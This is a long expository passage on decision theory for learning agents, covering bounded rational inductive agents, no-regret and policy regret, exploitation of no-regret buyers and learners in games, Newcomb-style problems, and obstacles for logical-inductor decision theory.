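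The argument about the digits also generalises. Suppose one option has unpredictable payoffs with means $\mu_t$ that an efficient rule can calculate. Unpredictable here means that the average gap between payoff and mean goes to zero on any infinite set of rounds that a feasible rule selects in advance. In calibration terms, a forecaster who stated the means would pass every feasible checking rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA's average reward is then at least the average of $\mu_t$ in the limit. They also prove this for payoffs that are truly random and independent, so a BRIA that chooses between lotteries learns to do at least as well as always taking the one with the highest calculable mean.

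The paper gives another version, based on Skeptic's capital, for payoffs of 0 or 1 with a mean of one half. It calls payoffs unpredictable if no feasible betting strategy can make Skeptic rich by betting on them at even odds. If the agent's average reward kept falling below one half by some fixed amount, Skeptic could get rich by making a small bet against the option in each test round, so the payoffs would not be unpredictable.

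All these results require payoffs that are unpredictable for the agent as well as for its hypotheses, because the agent influences when it tests them. If the agent could foresee the digits of π and its hypotheses could not, it might test the digit hypothesis only when the digit was 0. That hypothesis's record would then tend to minus infinity, and the agent could still be a BRIA while accepting a sure payment of 0.3 in nearly every round, even though regular betting would average 0.5.

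### Protection against money extraction

Oesterheld and colleagues interpret the guarantee for provable payoffs as a form of immunity to schemes that extract money from an agent. An agent that can always walk away with a certain amount will, on average, end up with at least that much.

For example, suppose the agent can keep $0.50 each day or exchange it for a set of bets that always returns $0.40. The guarantee implies that the share of days on which it makes the exchange goes to zero, but its total loss still grows without bound. One hypothesis recommends the exchange and promises $1, and the agent cannot keep its estimates at $1 when its rewards are at most $0.50. It therefore rejects this hypothesis infinitely often and has to test it infinitely often, losing 10 cents each time. An agent with coherent betting prices would never make this exchange, whereas a BRIA avoids such losses only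 on average and in the limit.

A BRIA also has some protection against a bookie who knows more mathematics than it does. Suppose the bookie can calculate remote digits of π and offers the bet for 0.50 only on days when the digit is 0. The bet then always loses, so the hypothesis that promises 0.49 for taking it fails its tests. The hypothesis that recommends keeping the money always delivers the reward it promises, so the agent still averages at least 0.50. However, the agent can miss gains that no hypothesis in the class can identify.

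### Why hypotheses have to make promises

An agent that ignored the promises and followed whichever rule had earned the most when tested could underrate a good rule. Decisions differ from round to round, and most of that rule's tests might happen when there is little to gain. Oesterheld and colleagues relate this seemingly simpler way of choosing rules to the law of effect in psychology, according to which animals repeat responses that were followed by satisfaction.

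In their example, each option is a number, and the agent receives the number it chooses. The first rule picks the largest number. The second picks the smallest number above one half, or the largest number if none is above one half. Suppose the options are 0.2 and 0.4 in odd rounds, and 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds.

| Rule | Reward in odd rounds | Reward in even rounds | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
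| Largest number | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Smallest above one half | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 |

If the agent tests the first rule only in odd rounds and the second only in even rounds, it records averages of 0.4 and 0.6 and prefers the worse rule.

Promises solve this because the agent judges each rule by what it promised for that round. The first rule can promise 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even ones, and it keeps both promises. An agent that estimates only 0.6 in even rounds would reject the rule infinitely often without evidence. A BRIA must therefore raise its estimates in even rounds to 0.9 and, to avoid overestimating, take the larger number in nearly all of them.

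Oesterheld and colleagues note that any deterministic schedule for testing the rules gives misleading results on some sequence of decision problems. For example, alternating between the rules gives biased results if the rewards depend on whether the round is odd or even. Random testing avoids the bias, as in a medical trial, and Exp4 relies on randomisation in a similar way. But it requires random draws that are independent of the decision problems, and Oesterheld and colleagues don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on a source of such draws.

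Promises don't completely remove the problem. A rule may identify the better option without predicting how large its payoff will be, so it can promise only the average. If the agent can tell which days will have low payoffs and tests the rule only on those days, the rule will appear to promise too much. The guarantee for unpredictable payoffs excludes this case by assumption.

### Acting on beliefs about untaken options

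Another approach uses a logical inductor, a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and treats them as prices. No efficiently computable betting strategy, called a trader, can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited loss. The agent takes its beliefs from the logical inductor and then chooses the option with the highest expected reward. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) explains why this can fail. In its example, an agent outputs either 5 or 10 and receives that number as its reward. The agent ought to learn to output 10, but logical induction doesn't guarantee this, because the agent never observes the results of actions it does not take. If it believes outputting 10 would turn out badly, it will keep outputting 5 and never discover the mistake.

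A BRIA has to discover that outputting 10 earns a reward of 10. With the rewards divided by 10, the hypothesis that recommends outputting 10 and promises a reward of 1 has a perfect record on any test set, so the agent can reject it only finitely often.

This ability carries a risk that forecasters don't face, because an agent can test a hypothesis only by doing what it recommends, even if that proves disastrous. Oesterheld explains to Filan that we can check someone's predictions while ignoring them, but if we ignore advice to exercise more, we never learn whether it was good. Forecasts can also be tested in a market by giving a new trader a little money, which hardly affects the prices, and seeing whether the trader grows rich.

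For the same reason, a BRIA is a poor substitute for a logical inductor. Suppose its options are possible prices for a share that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads. According to Oesterheld, it will choose one half with a frequency that tends to 1, but will also choose every other price infinitely often. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could also give the agent coherent estimates. They conjecture that logical inductors combined with random or pseudo-random choices could be used to build BRIAs.

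### Plans with several steps

The theory covers only rewards in the current round. Oesterheld suggests in the interview that an agent could treat a whole plan as a single option or, in a task that regularly restarts, each run as a separate decision. For a task that never restarts, hypotheses could promise a discounted total of future rewards, in which a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes tomorrow and 0.81 the day after. The auction would then pay the winner gradually as the rewards arrive. He thinks this probably works but has not analysed it in detail.

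A hypothesis with a good plan for the next 100 steps has to promise less from the start, because a worthless hypothesis may outbid it in the auction at, say, step 50 and ruin the plan.

Selling all the steps together would prevent such interruptions, but the auction would then need a rule for reselling a plan already under way. Suppose a plan pays 0.9 or 0.3, depending on a coin toss after the first step, so it is worth 0.6 on average. If the owner has to sell to anyone who offers slightly more than the original price, another hypothesis can wait for the toss and buy the plan only when the result is good. The owner then gets about the original price back after a good toss and 0.3 after a bad one. It can therefore bid only about 0.3 at the start without expecting a loss, and a first step with a sure reward of 0.4 would win the auction. Competition among later buyers could raise the resale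 price to 0.9 and restore the plan's value to its owner, but only if several hypotheses account for the coin. If owners never have to sell, a hypothesis that starts rich can buy up long plans cheaply and use the income to keep others out.

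## When outcomes depend on what the agent does

External regret compares the agent's reward with what another action would have earned if everyone else's moves had stayed the same. This comparison is reasonable when nobody reacts to the agent, but doubtful when an opponent remembers the agent's moves, plans around its learning algorithm, or predicts its choice. In these cases the earlier sections' guarantees can conflict, and some of them lead the agent to choose the action that earns less reward.

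### An opponent who copies

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table shows the row player's reward.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the opponent cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the player's previous move. A player who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. With the opponent's moves held fixed, cooperating would have earned less in every round, so this player has no external regret and no swap regret. But the player would have earned 3 per round by always cooperating.

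No-regret algorithms get the poor result. Each time the player cooperates, its regret relative to always defecting rises by at least 1. Rewards range over 5 units, so Hedge's regret bound for 10,000 rounds is about 294. The player therefore cooperates in at most about 294 rounds on average, and its average reward is at most about 1.09.

Policy regret, which Arora and colleagues proposed as a remedy, takes the opponent's reactions into account. Let $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the reward in round t as a function of all the player's moves so far. Then

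$$\text{policy regret}=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a,\dots,a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

Against an oblivious adversary, policy regret equals external regret. Against the copying opponent, constant defection has a policy regret of 3T − (T + 4) = 2T − 4.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether a player with no policy regret also has no external regret. The copying opponent is a counterexample. Low policy regret against it requires averaging nearly 3 per round, so the player must cooperate in nearly every round. The opponent then cooperates in nearly every round too. Against those same moves, defecting would have earned 5 per round instead of 3, so the player's external regret is about 2 per round. No player can therefore keep both kinds of regret low against this opponent.

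### When low policy regret is attainable

Arora and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory. Their proof uses the earlier example of an adversary who punishes a particular first move forever. If the player makes that move with probability p, the policy regret is about pT. With two actions, the adversary can choose to punish a first move that the player makes with probability at least one half.

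A similar problem arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One possible opponent always cooperates, and another cooperates until the player first defects and then defects forever. The player can't tell them apart without defecting. A player who first defects in round s earns at least 2(s − 1) less than constant defection would earn against the unconditional cooperator, and at least 2(T − s) − 2 less than constant cooperation would earn against the unforgiving opponent. These two bounds add up to 2T − 4, so the player falls short by at least T − 2 against one of the opponents.

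A player can achieve low policy regret if the opponent's behaviour depends only on the player's last m moves. For the copying opponent, m = 1. Arora and colleagues' method divides the game into batches of τ rounds and runs an ordinary bandit algorithm, such as Exp3, with each batch treated as a single round. The player repeats one action throughout a batch, and the algorithm receives only the average reward at the end.

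After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent remembers only the current action, so the rewards are the same as if the player had always chosen it. In a 47-round batch against the copying opponent, cooperation averages at least 2.94 per round, because at most one round earns 0 and the rest earn 3. Defection averages at most 1.09, so the algorithm learns to cooperate.

For losses between 0 and 1, the policy regret is at most

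$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau,$$

where R(J) is the algorithm's external regret bound for J rounds. Longer batches make the middle term smaller, since the opponent has to adjust to a new action less often, but they also give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. With Exp3 and the best batch length, the bound is of order $T^{2/3}$ instead of √T. For two actions, a million rounds and m = 1, the best length is about 47, and the policy regret is at most about 0.043 per round. Multiplied by the range of rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is 0.21, so the player averages at least 2.79 against the copying opponent.

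The player doesn't need to know m, although the bound grows with it. The method also works for swap regret and for comparisons with strategies that change action a limited number of times. Arora and colleagues gave no lower bounds, and they left open whether Exp3 needs the batches. They showed that unmodified Exp3 can fail against an adversary with a long memory. If the adversary repeats Exp3's calculations and sets each action's loss equal to the probability Exp3 currently gives it, the probabilities even out and the player's total loss grows in proportion to T. A player who stuck to any single action would have suffered only sublinear loss.

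### Selling to a learner

An opponent can also exploit a learner without reacting to its moves. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer whose value for it changes at random. The paper cites evidence that bidding for advertisements on Bing is largely consistent with no-regret learning.

Their results concern mean-based algorithms, which rarely choose an action whose total reward so far is well below that of the best action. Common versions of Hedge and Exp3 are mean-based. In the paper's example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter, so its average value is 1/2. The best fixed price earns the seller 1/4 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

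The seller can do better with a simple plan. The buyer may bid 0 and get nothing, or bid 1 and get the item. For the first 600 rounds a bid of 1 costs nothing, and for the last 600 it costs 1. The buyer keeps a separate record of each bid's results for each value:

- When the item is worth 1, bidding 1 never loses money, so the buyer always bids.
- When it is worth 1/2, the buyer gains 1/2 per purchase in the free period and then loses 1/2 per purchase. The earlier gains last until the final round, so the buyer keeps bidding.
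- When it is worth 1/4, the buyer gains 1/4 per purchase and then loses 3/4. The gains run out after round 800, and the buyer stops.

The seller therefore earns 400 in total: 200 in rounds 601 to 800, when the buyer always buys, and 200 afterwards, when the buyer buys half the time. The buyer has no regret, because for each value it did at least as well as it would have by never bidding or always bidding.

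With more options and more careful timing, the seller can get as close to the item's total value as desired, or nearly 600 in this example. A single auction works for every distribution of values, so the seller doesn't need to know how much the item is worth to the buyer. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several buyers whose values are drawn independently from the same distribution.

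These auctions rely on buyers who will bid more than the item is worth to them, but a buyer who never overbids can still lose out. Suppose winning bidders pay what they bid, and the seller accepts bids of 1/2 from the start but bids of 1/4 only after round 400. When the item is worth 1, the buyer keeps bidding 1/2 to the end, because the total profit from bidding 1/4 doesn't catch up until round 1,200. The seller earns 350. Braverman and colleagues show that the best plan of this kind is an auction in which the lowest acceptable bid falls over time. Its revenue can be many times that of the best fixed price and still be a tiny fraction of the item's total value.

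Braverman and colleagues point out that a buyer who keeps paying 1 for something worth 1/2 looks foolish only to someone who knows the seller's plan, since the buyer can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or temporary. They also give a no-regret algorithm that avoids this exploitation. When the item is worth 1/2, the buyer also compares its results with what it would have earned by bidding as it did when the item was worth less. In the example, the buyer stopped bidding after round 800 when the item was worth 1/4. If it had done the same at a value of 1/2, it would have gained about 50 over those rounds instead of breaking even. Against a buyer that also has no regret under this comparison, the seller can earn at most a sublinear amount more than it would from the best fixed price.

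### Beating the commitment value

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, ask the same question about games in general. One player, the optimiser, knows that the other is a learner. The natural benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimiser could earn by publicly committing to a mixture of actions and letting the learner choose its best reply.

The optimiser can earn nearly this much per round against any no-regret learner, provided none of the learner's actions is redundant. An action is redundant if some mixture of the learner's other actions always does at least as well. The optimiser plays the commitment mixture, adjusted slightly so that the desired reply is strictly better than every other. Any other reply then adds to the learner's regret, so the learner can choose it in only a sublinear number of rounds.

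A slightly simplified version of Deng and colleagues' example shows how the optimiser can earn more. Each cell gives the optimiser's reward, then the learner's.

| Optimiser | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Mid, and the optimiser gets −2. If it commits to playing Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 however the learner replies. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

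Suppose the optimiser now plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. For simplicity, we ignore the first round and assume the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. A mean-based learner behaves almost the same way in a long game.

| Rounds | Optimiser | Learner | Totals for Left, Mid and Right at the end | Optimiser earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
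| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

The optimiser earns 0.9 per round, although the Stackelberg value is 0. Mid fell so far behind while the optimiser played Top that the learner doesn't switch to it during the second half, even though it is then the best reply.

The learner's total reward is 0, the most any single action would have earned, so its external regret is zero. Its policy regret is also zero, because the optimiser's moves were fixed in advance. But its swap regret is 450, since replacing Right with Mid would have gained 1 in each of the last 450 rounds. Swap regret therefore detects this exploitation and policy regret doesn't, whereas the reverse was true for constant defection against the copying opponent.

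Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner has no swap regret, the optimiser's total gain over the Stackelberg value grows at most sublinearly with the number of rounds. Across the rounds in which the learner plays a given action b, the optimiser's actions form some mixture. Because the learner has no swap regret, b must be close to the best reply to that mixture, apart from a negligible share of rounds. The optimiser could therefore have obtained about the same average by committing to the mixture, and no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value.

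The same limit holds for learners with no external regret in games where the two players' rewards always add up to the same amount. It also holds in games where the learner has only two actions, because a learner with no external regret then has no swap regret either.

Low swap regret is also necessary for protection in every game. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any learner without it, there is a game in which the optimiser can beat the Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to T. The proof constructs this game from a sequence on which the learner has high swap regret.

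These results apply to calibrated Stackelberg games, in which the learner makes calibrated forecasts of the optimiser's actions and plays the best reply to each, breaking ties consistently. The forecasts keep the learner's swap regret low, so the optimiser can't do better than the Stackelberg value in the long run. The optimiser can get arbitrarily close to that value, because low swap regret implies low external regret.

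The optimiser can do worse against several learners than against one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two no-regret learners in which the optimiser earns less than the Stackelberg value, defined here as the most it can earn by committing to a strategy when the learners respond with a Nash equilibrium. The optimiser can still guarantee a weaker benchmark, in which the learners respond with a correlated equilibrium.

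The best plan against a mean-based learner is harder to find. Because the learner's behaviour depends almost entirely on the totals for its actions, Deng and colleagues describe the task as steering a point whose coordinates are those totals. They conjecture that some best plan needs only as many steps as the learner has actions, possibly repeated in ever longer cycles. They leave open how to compute it.

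### An offer that pays only if refused

In the remaining cases, the agent's choice has been predicted. Oesterheld and colleagues give the Simplified Adversarial Offer as an extreme example. The agent chooses between a sure payment of 1/2 and a gamble that pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, takes the sure payment, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that knows every logical fact can't choose consistently here, because it knows what its own program will output. If the program takes the sure payment, the gamble is worth 1, so the agent should take the gamble. If the program takes the gamble, the gamble is worth 0, so the agent should take the sure payment.

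Now suppose the offer recurs every round and a deterministic agent takes the sure payment in a fraction q of the rounds. It earns q/2 per round, because the gamble pays nothing whenever the agent takes it. With the predictions held fixed, always gambling would have earned q, and always taking the sure payment would have earned 1/2. The regret per round is therefore

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\,q\right)-\frac q2,$$

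which is never below 1/4. No deterministic agent is Hannan consistent on this problem. The agent with the least regret takes each option half the time and earns 1/4 per round, while an agent that always takes the sure payment earns 1/2 but has a regret of 1/2.

This calculation assumes that, in rounds when the agent took the sure payment, the gamble would have paid 1 if the agent had taken it. On another view, the program would then have chosen the gamble and the gamble would have paid 0, so always taking the sure payment leaves nothing to regret. Which view is correct depends on whether we should hold the prediction fixed when we imagine a different choice.

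The criterion for a BRIA avoids the question because it uses only rewards that the agent actually received. Since one option guarantees 1/2, a BRIA must average at least 1/2 per round in the limit, which it can do only by taking that option in all but a vanishing share of rounds. A hypothesis may recommend the gamble and promise a reward of 1, but the agent receives 0 every time it tests that hypothesis.

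### When minimising regret minimises reward

Randomisation makes Hannan consistency possible again if the agent's draws are independent of how the rewards are set. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that minimising regret may still be the wrong aim. Their example is a version of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the usual version, the agent can take either a closed box alone or both the box and a visible 1,000 dollars. The box contains a million dollars only if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only the box.

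In Oesterheld and colleagues' version, the rewards depend on the probability p with which the agent chooses option 1. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 always pays p/4 more. The agent's expected reward is

$$\frac14+\frac p2+\frac{p(1-p)}4.$$

Option 2 would have paid 1/4 + 3p/4, so the agent's regret is p²/4. Both reward and regret increase with p.

| Chance of choosing option 1 | Expected reward | Regret |
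|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An agent that minimises regret therefore always chooses option 2 and earns the lowest possible reward. It keeps its regret low by reducing what option 1 would pay. If we change the problem so that both options pay 1/4 + p/2, every agent has zero regret, but always choosing option 1 earns three times as much as always choosing option 2.

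A causal decision theorist would dispute this use of the example. According to causal decision theory, an agent should choose the option with the best effects, holding fixed whatever the choice cannot influence. The predictor has already set the rewards by the time the agent chooses. The reward for option 2 is p/4 higher than for option 1 whenever p is above zero, so an agent that chooses option 1 loses that amount. Agents with a high p receive more because the predictor set higher rewards for them, not because option 1 is a better choice. On this view, regret correctly measures what the agent lost by its choice.

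The causal decision theorist can also agree that a high p is worth having. Someone who writes the agent's program before the predictor reads it influences the rewards, so under causal decision theory, that person should write a program with p = 1. The disagreement is about an agent already facing the options. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that the rational choice in Newcomb's problem is controversial, but they consider it undesirable for a theory to require the lowest reward here.

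A defender of regret could instead use policy regret, which here compares the agent's earnings with what it would have earned by always choosing option 1, taking into account how the predictions would have changed. By this measure, always choosing option 1 has no regret and always choosing option 2 has a regret of 0.5 per round. The example therefore counts against external regret but not against every form of regret. However, no agent can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent with a long memory.

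### Whether rational agents need to randomise

Oesterheld and colleagues also object to making rationality depend on randomisation. They concede that artificial agents can nearly always randomise in practice. To predict such an agent's choices, an adversary would need its source code, the exact state of the machine and all its random inputs, such as noise in a video stream. But they think a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the decision problems an agent faces. An agent could lack access to independent randomness, and it would be odd for the theory to work only because such situations are rare.

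One reply is that a BRIA also needs a special advantage, namely more computing time than its hypotheses. Hannan consistency may be impossible without a source of randomness, but this doesn't show that an agent that has one should ignore it.

Randomising without regret doesn't always give the highest reward either. Suppose the adversary in the Simplified Adversarial Offer runs a separate copy of the agent's program with its own random draws. If the agent takes the sure payment with probability q, the gamble pays 1 with probability q, and the agent earns q/2 + q(1 − q) on average. The agent has no regret at q = 1/2, where both options are worth 1/2. At q = 3/4 it would earn more, 0.5625, but it would have a regret of 0.1875 because the gamble would be worth 0.75. A no-regret learner would respond by gambling more often, which would reduce the gamble's value until it was no better than the sure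 payment.

### Cooperation between inductive agents

Oesterheld and colleagues say that BRIAs generally agree with evidential decision theory, in which an option's value is the reward expected given that the agent takes it. In Newcomb's problem, a BRIA learns to take only the closed box because the hypothesis that recommends this can accurately predict a reward of a million dollars.

But a BRIA does no better than a no-regret learner against the opponent who copies its last move. Consider the hypothesis that always recommends defecting, and promises 5 if the agent cooperated in the previous round and 1 otherwise. (Dividing all rewards by 5 puts them between 0 and 1, as the theory requires.) Following this hypothesis always earns the promised reward, so the agent's average reward must be at least the average promise in the limit. Cooperating earns 1 or 2 less than promised, so the agent must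 defect in nearly every round. It then earns about 1 per round, instead of the 3 it would get by always cooperating. This happens because the theory covers only the current reward, not the effect of cooperating on the opponent's next move.

Two BRIAs can nevertheless cooperate with each other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, the game theory term for a result that many different outcomes are possible. If a pattern of joint play gives each player more than it could guarantee with a single fixed action, then for any classes of hypotheses there are two BRIAs whose frequencies of play come as close as we like to that pattern. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation qualifies because it gives each player more than the 1 it could guarantee by defecting.

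The proof constructs the two agents together. In the following example with invented figures, they share random draws that their hypotheses cannot predict, and each agent always estimates a reward of 2.5:

- In 96% of rounds, both agents cooperate and neither tests a hypothesis.
- In 2% of rounds, one agent tests hypotheses. It defects in half of these rounds and cooperates in the other half, while its partner always defects.
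- In the remaining 2%, they exchange roles.

Each agent averages 2.95, so neither overestimates. An agent rejects only hypotheses that promise more than 2.5. When it tests such a hypothesis, the partner is defecting, so the reward is 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, and the hypothesis's record falls by more than 1.5 per test. A hypothesis can't avoid these tests by promising a lot only in ordinary rounds, because it has no information about which rounds those are. Both agents therefore satisfy the criterion while cooperating almost all the time.

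No-regret learners, by contrast, always end up defecting in nearly every round. The result also differs from the usual folk theorems for repeated games, in which players cooperate to avoid later punishment, because a BRIA would ignore such punishment. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the theory could help explain cooperation even in a game played once.

The result depends heavily on how the agents choose their tests. If one agent had defected in an ordinary round, with the random draws unchanged, it would have earned 5. The agents never learn this from their tests, which take place only when the partner defects. A causal decision theorist could therefore say that the agents cooperate because their evidence is biased. An evidential decision theorist could reply that these agents never actually receive 5 for following a hypothesis that recommends defecting.

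The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. It also allows pairs of BRIAs that nearly always defect and earn barely more than 1. It rules out only a long-run average payoff below what a player could guarantee with a fixed action. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the frequencies of play between BRIAs converge to Nash or correlated equilibria.

### Choosing actions with a logical inductor

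A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements so that no efficiently computable trader can exploit it by trading at prices equal to those probabilities. Since an agent's program is a mathematical object, the inductor can estimate the reward that would follow from each of the program's possible outputs. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes two obstacles to choosing the output with the highest estimated reward.

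The first obstacle, described earlier, is that an agent that never tries outputting 10 may keep outputting 5, although 10 would earn more. Garrabrant shows that this is possible with an example in which one trader starts with most of the money. The trader buys and sells bets that are cancelled unless the agent outputs 10, and uses them to push the estimated reward for 10 down to zero. The agent then outputs 5, so the bets are cancelled, the trader loses nothing and it can do the same in the next round. In a reply to the post, Sam Eisenstat says that making the inductor respect simple logical consequences of what has already been proved can solve this example. He adds that this doesn't help when the agent can't prove what its actions would lead to.

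A more general fix is to explore. Whenever the inductor's probability for some output falls below a small number ε, the agent produces that output. The cancelled bets then sometimes take effect, and the agent learns to output 10 in all but a fraction of about ε of the rounds. But an exploratory action may be disastrous. It may also have different results from the same action taken deliberately, because it is harder to predict.

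Garrabrant illustrates this with a form of Newcomb's problem in which the agent's own inductor makes the prediction. The agent receives its output plus 100 times the probability that the inductor assigned to the output 5. (Garrabrant divides all rewards by 1,000.) If the agent nearly always outputs 5, it earns close to 105. But the agent can look up the probability before choosing, and outputting 10 earns 5 more than outputting 5 whatever the probability is. Exploration confirms this, since the inductor cannot predict when the agent will explore. The agent therefore learns to output 10, the probability of 5 falls to about ε, and the agent earns about 10 + 100ε. For the same reason, such an agent learns to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it.

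A BRIA would not solve this problem if its hypotheses also had access to the inductor's probability. A hypothesis could recommend outputting 10 and promise exactly the resulting reward. As with the copying opponent, it would always keep its promise, and the agent would have to output 10 in nearly every round. In Newcomb's problem, a BRIA takes only the closed box if its hypotheses don't have access to the prediction in advance.

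The second obstacle is information that the agent would have done better to ignore. Suppose the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, then outputs 5 or 10. It again receives the number it outputs as a reward. If the coin lands heads, the agent also receives 100 times the probability that a powerful predictor assigns to its outputting 5 after tails. The predictor hasn't seen the result but can work out what the agent would do in either case.

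| Agent's rule | Reward after heads | Reward after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always output 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Output 10 after heads and 5 after tails | 110 | 5 | 57.5 |

Before the toss, the agent would want to follow the second rule. But after tails the bonus is no longer available, so outputting 10 earns more, and after heads the agent can't change what it would have done after tails. An agent that chooses with a logical inductor therefore learns to output 10 nearly always. It would prefer to be replaced by an agent that decides differently, which Garrabrant considers a bad sign for any decision theory. He compares this to poker, where a player may do better in the long run by sometimes playing against the strength of their hand so that opponents can't infer it.

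Under updateless decision theory, an agent handles such cases by choosing a complete rule for mapping observations to actions, based on the beliefs it held before observing anything. A Bayesian agent can do this by going back to its prior. Garrabrant knew of no way to do the same with a logical inductor, because its beliefs do not come from updating a fixed prior.
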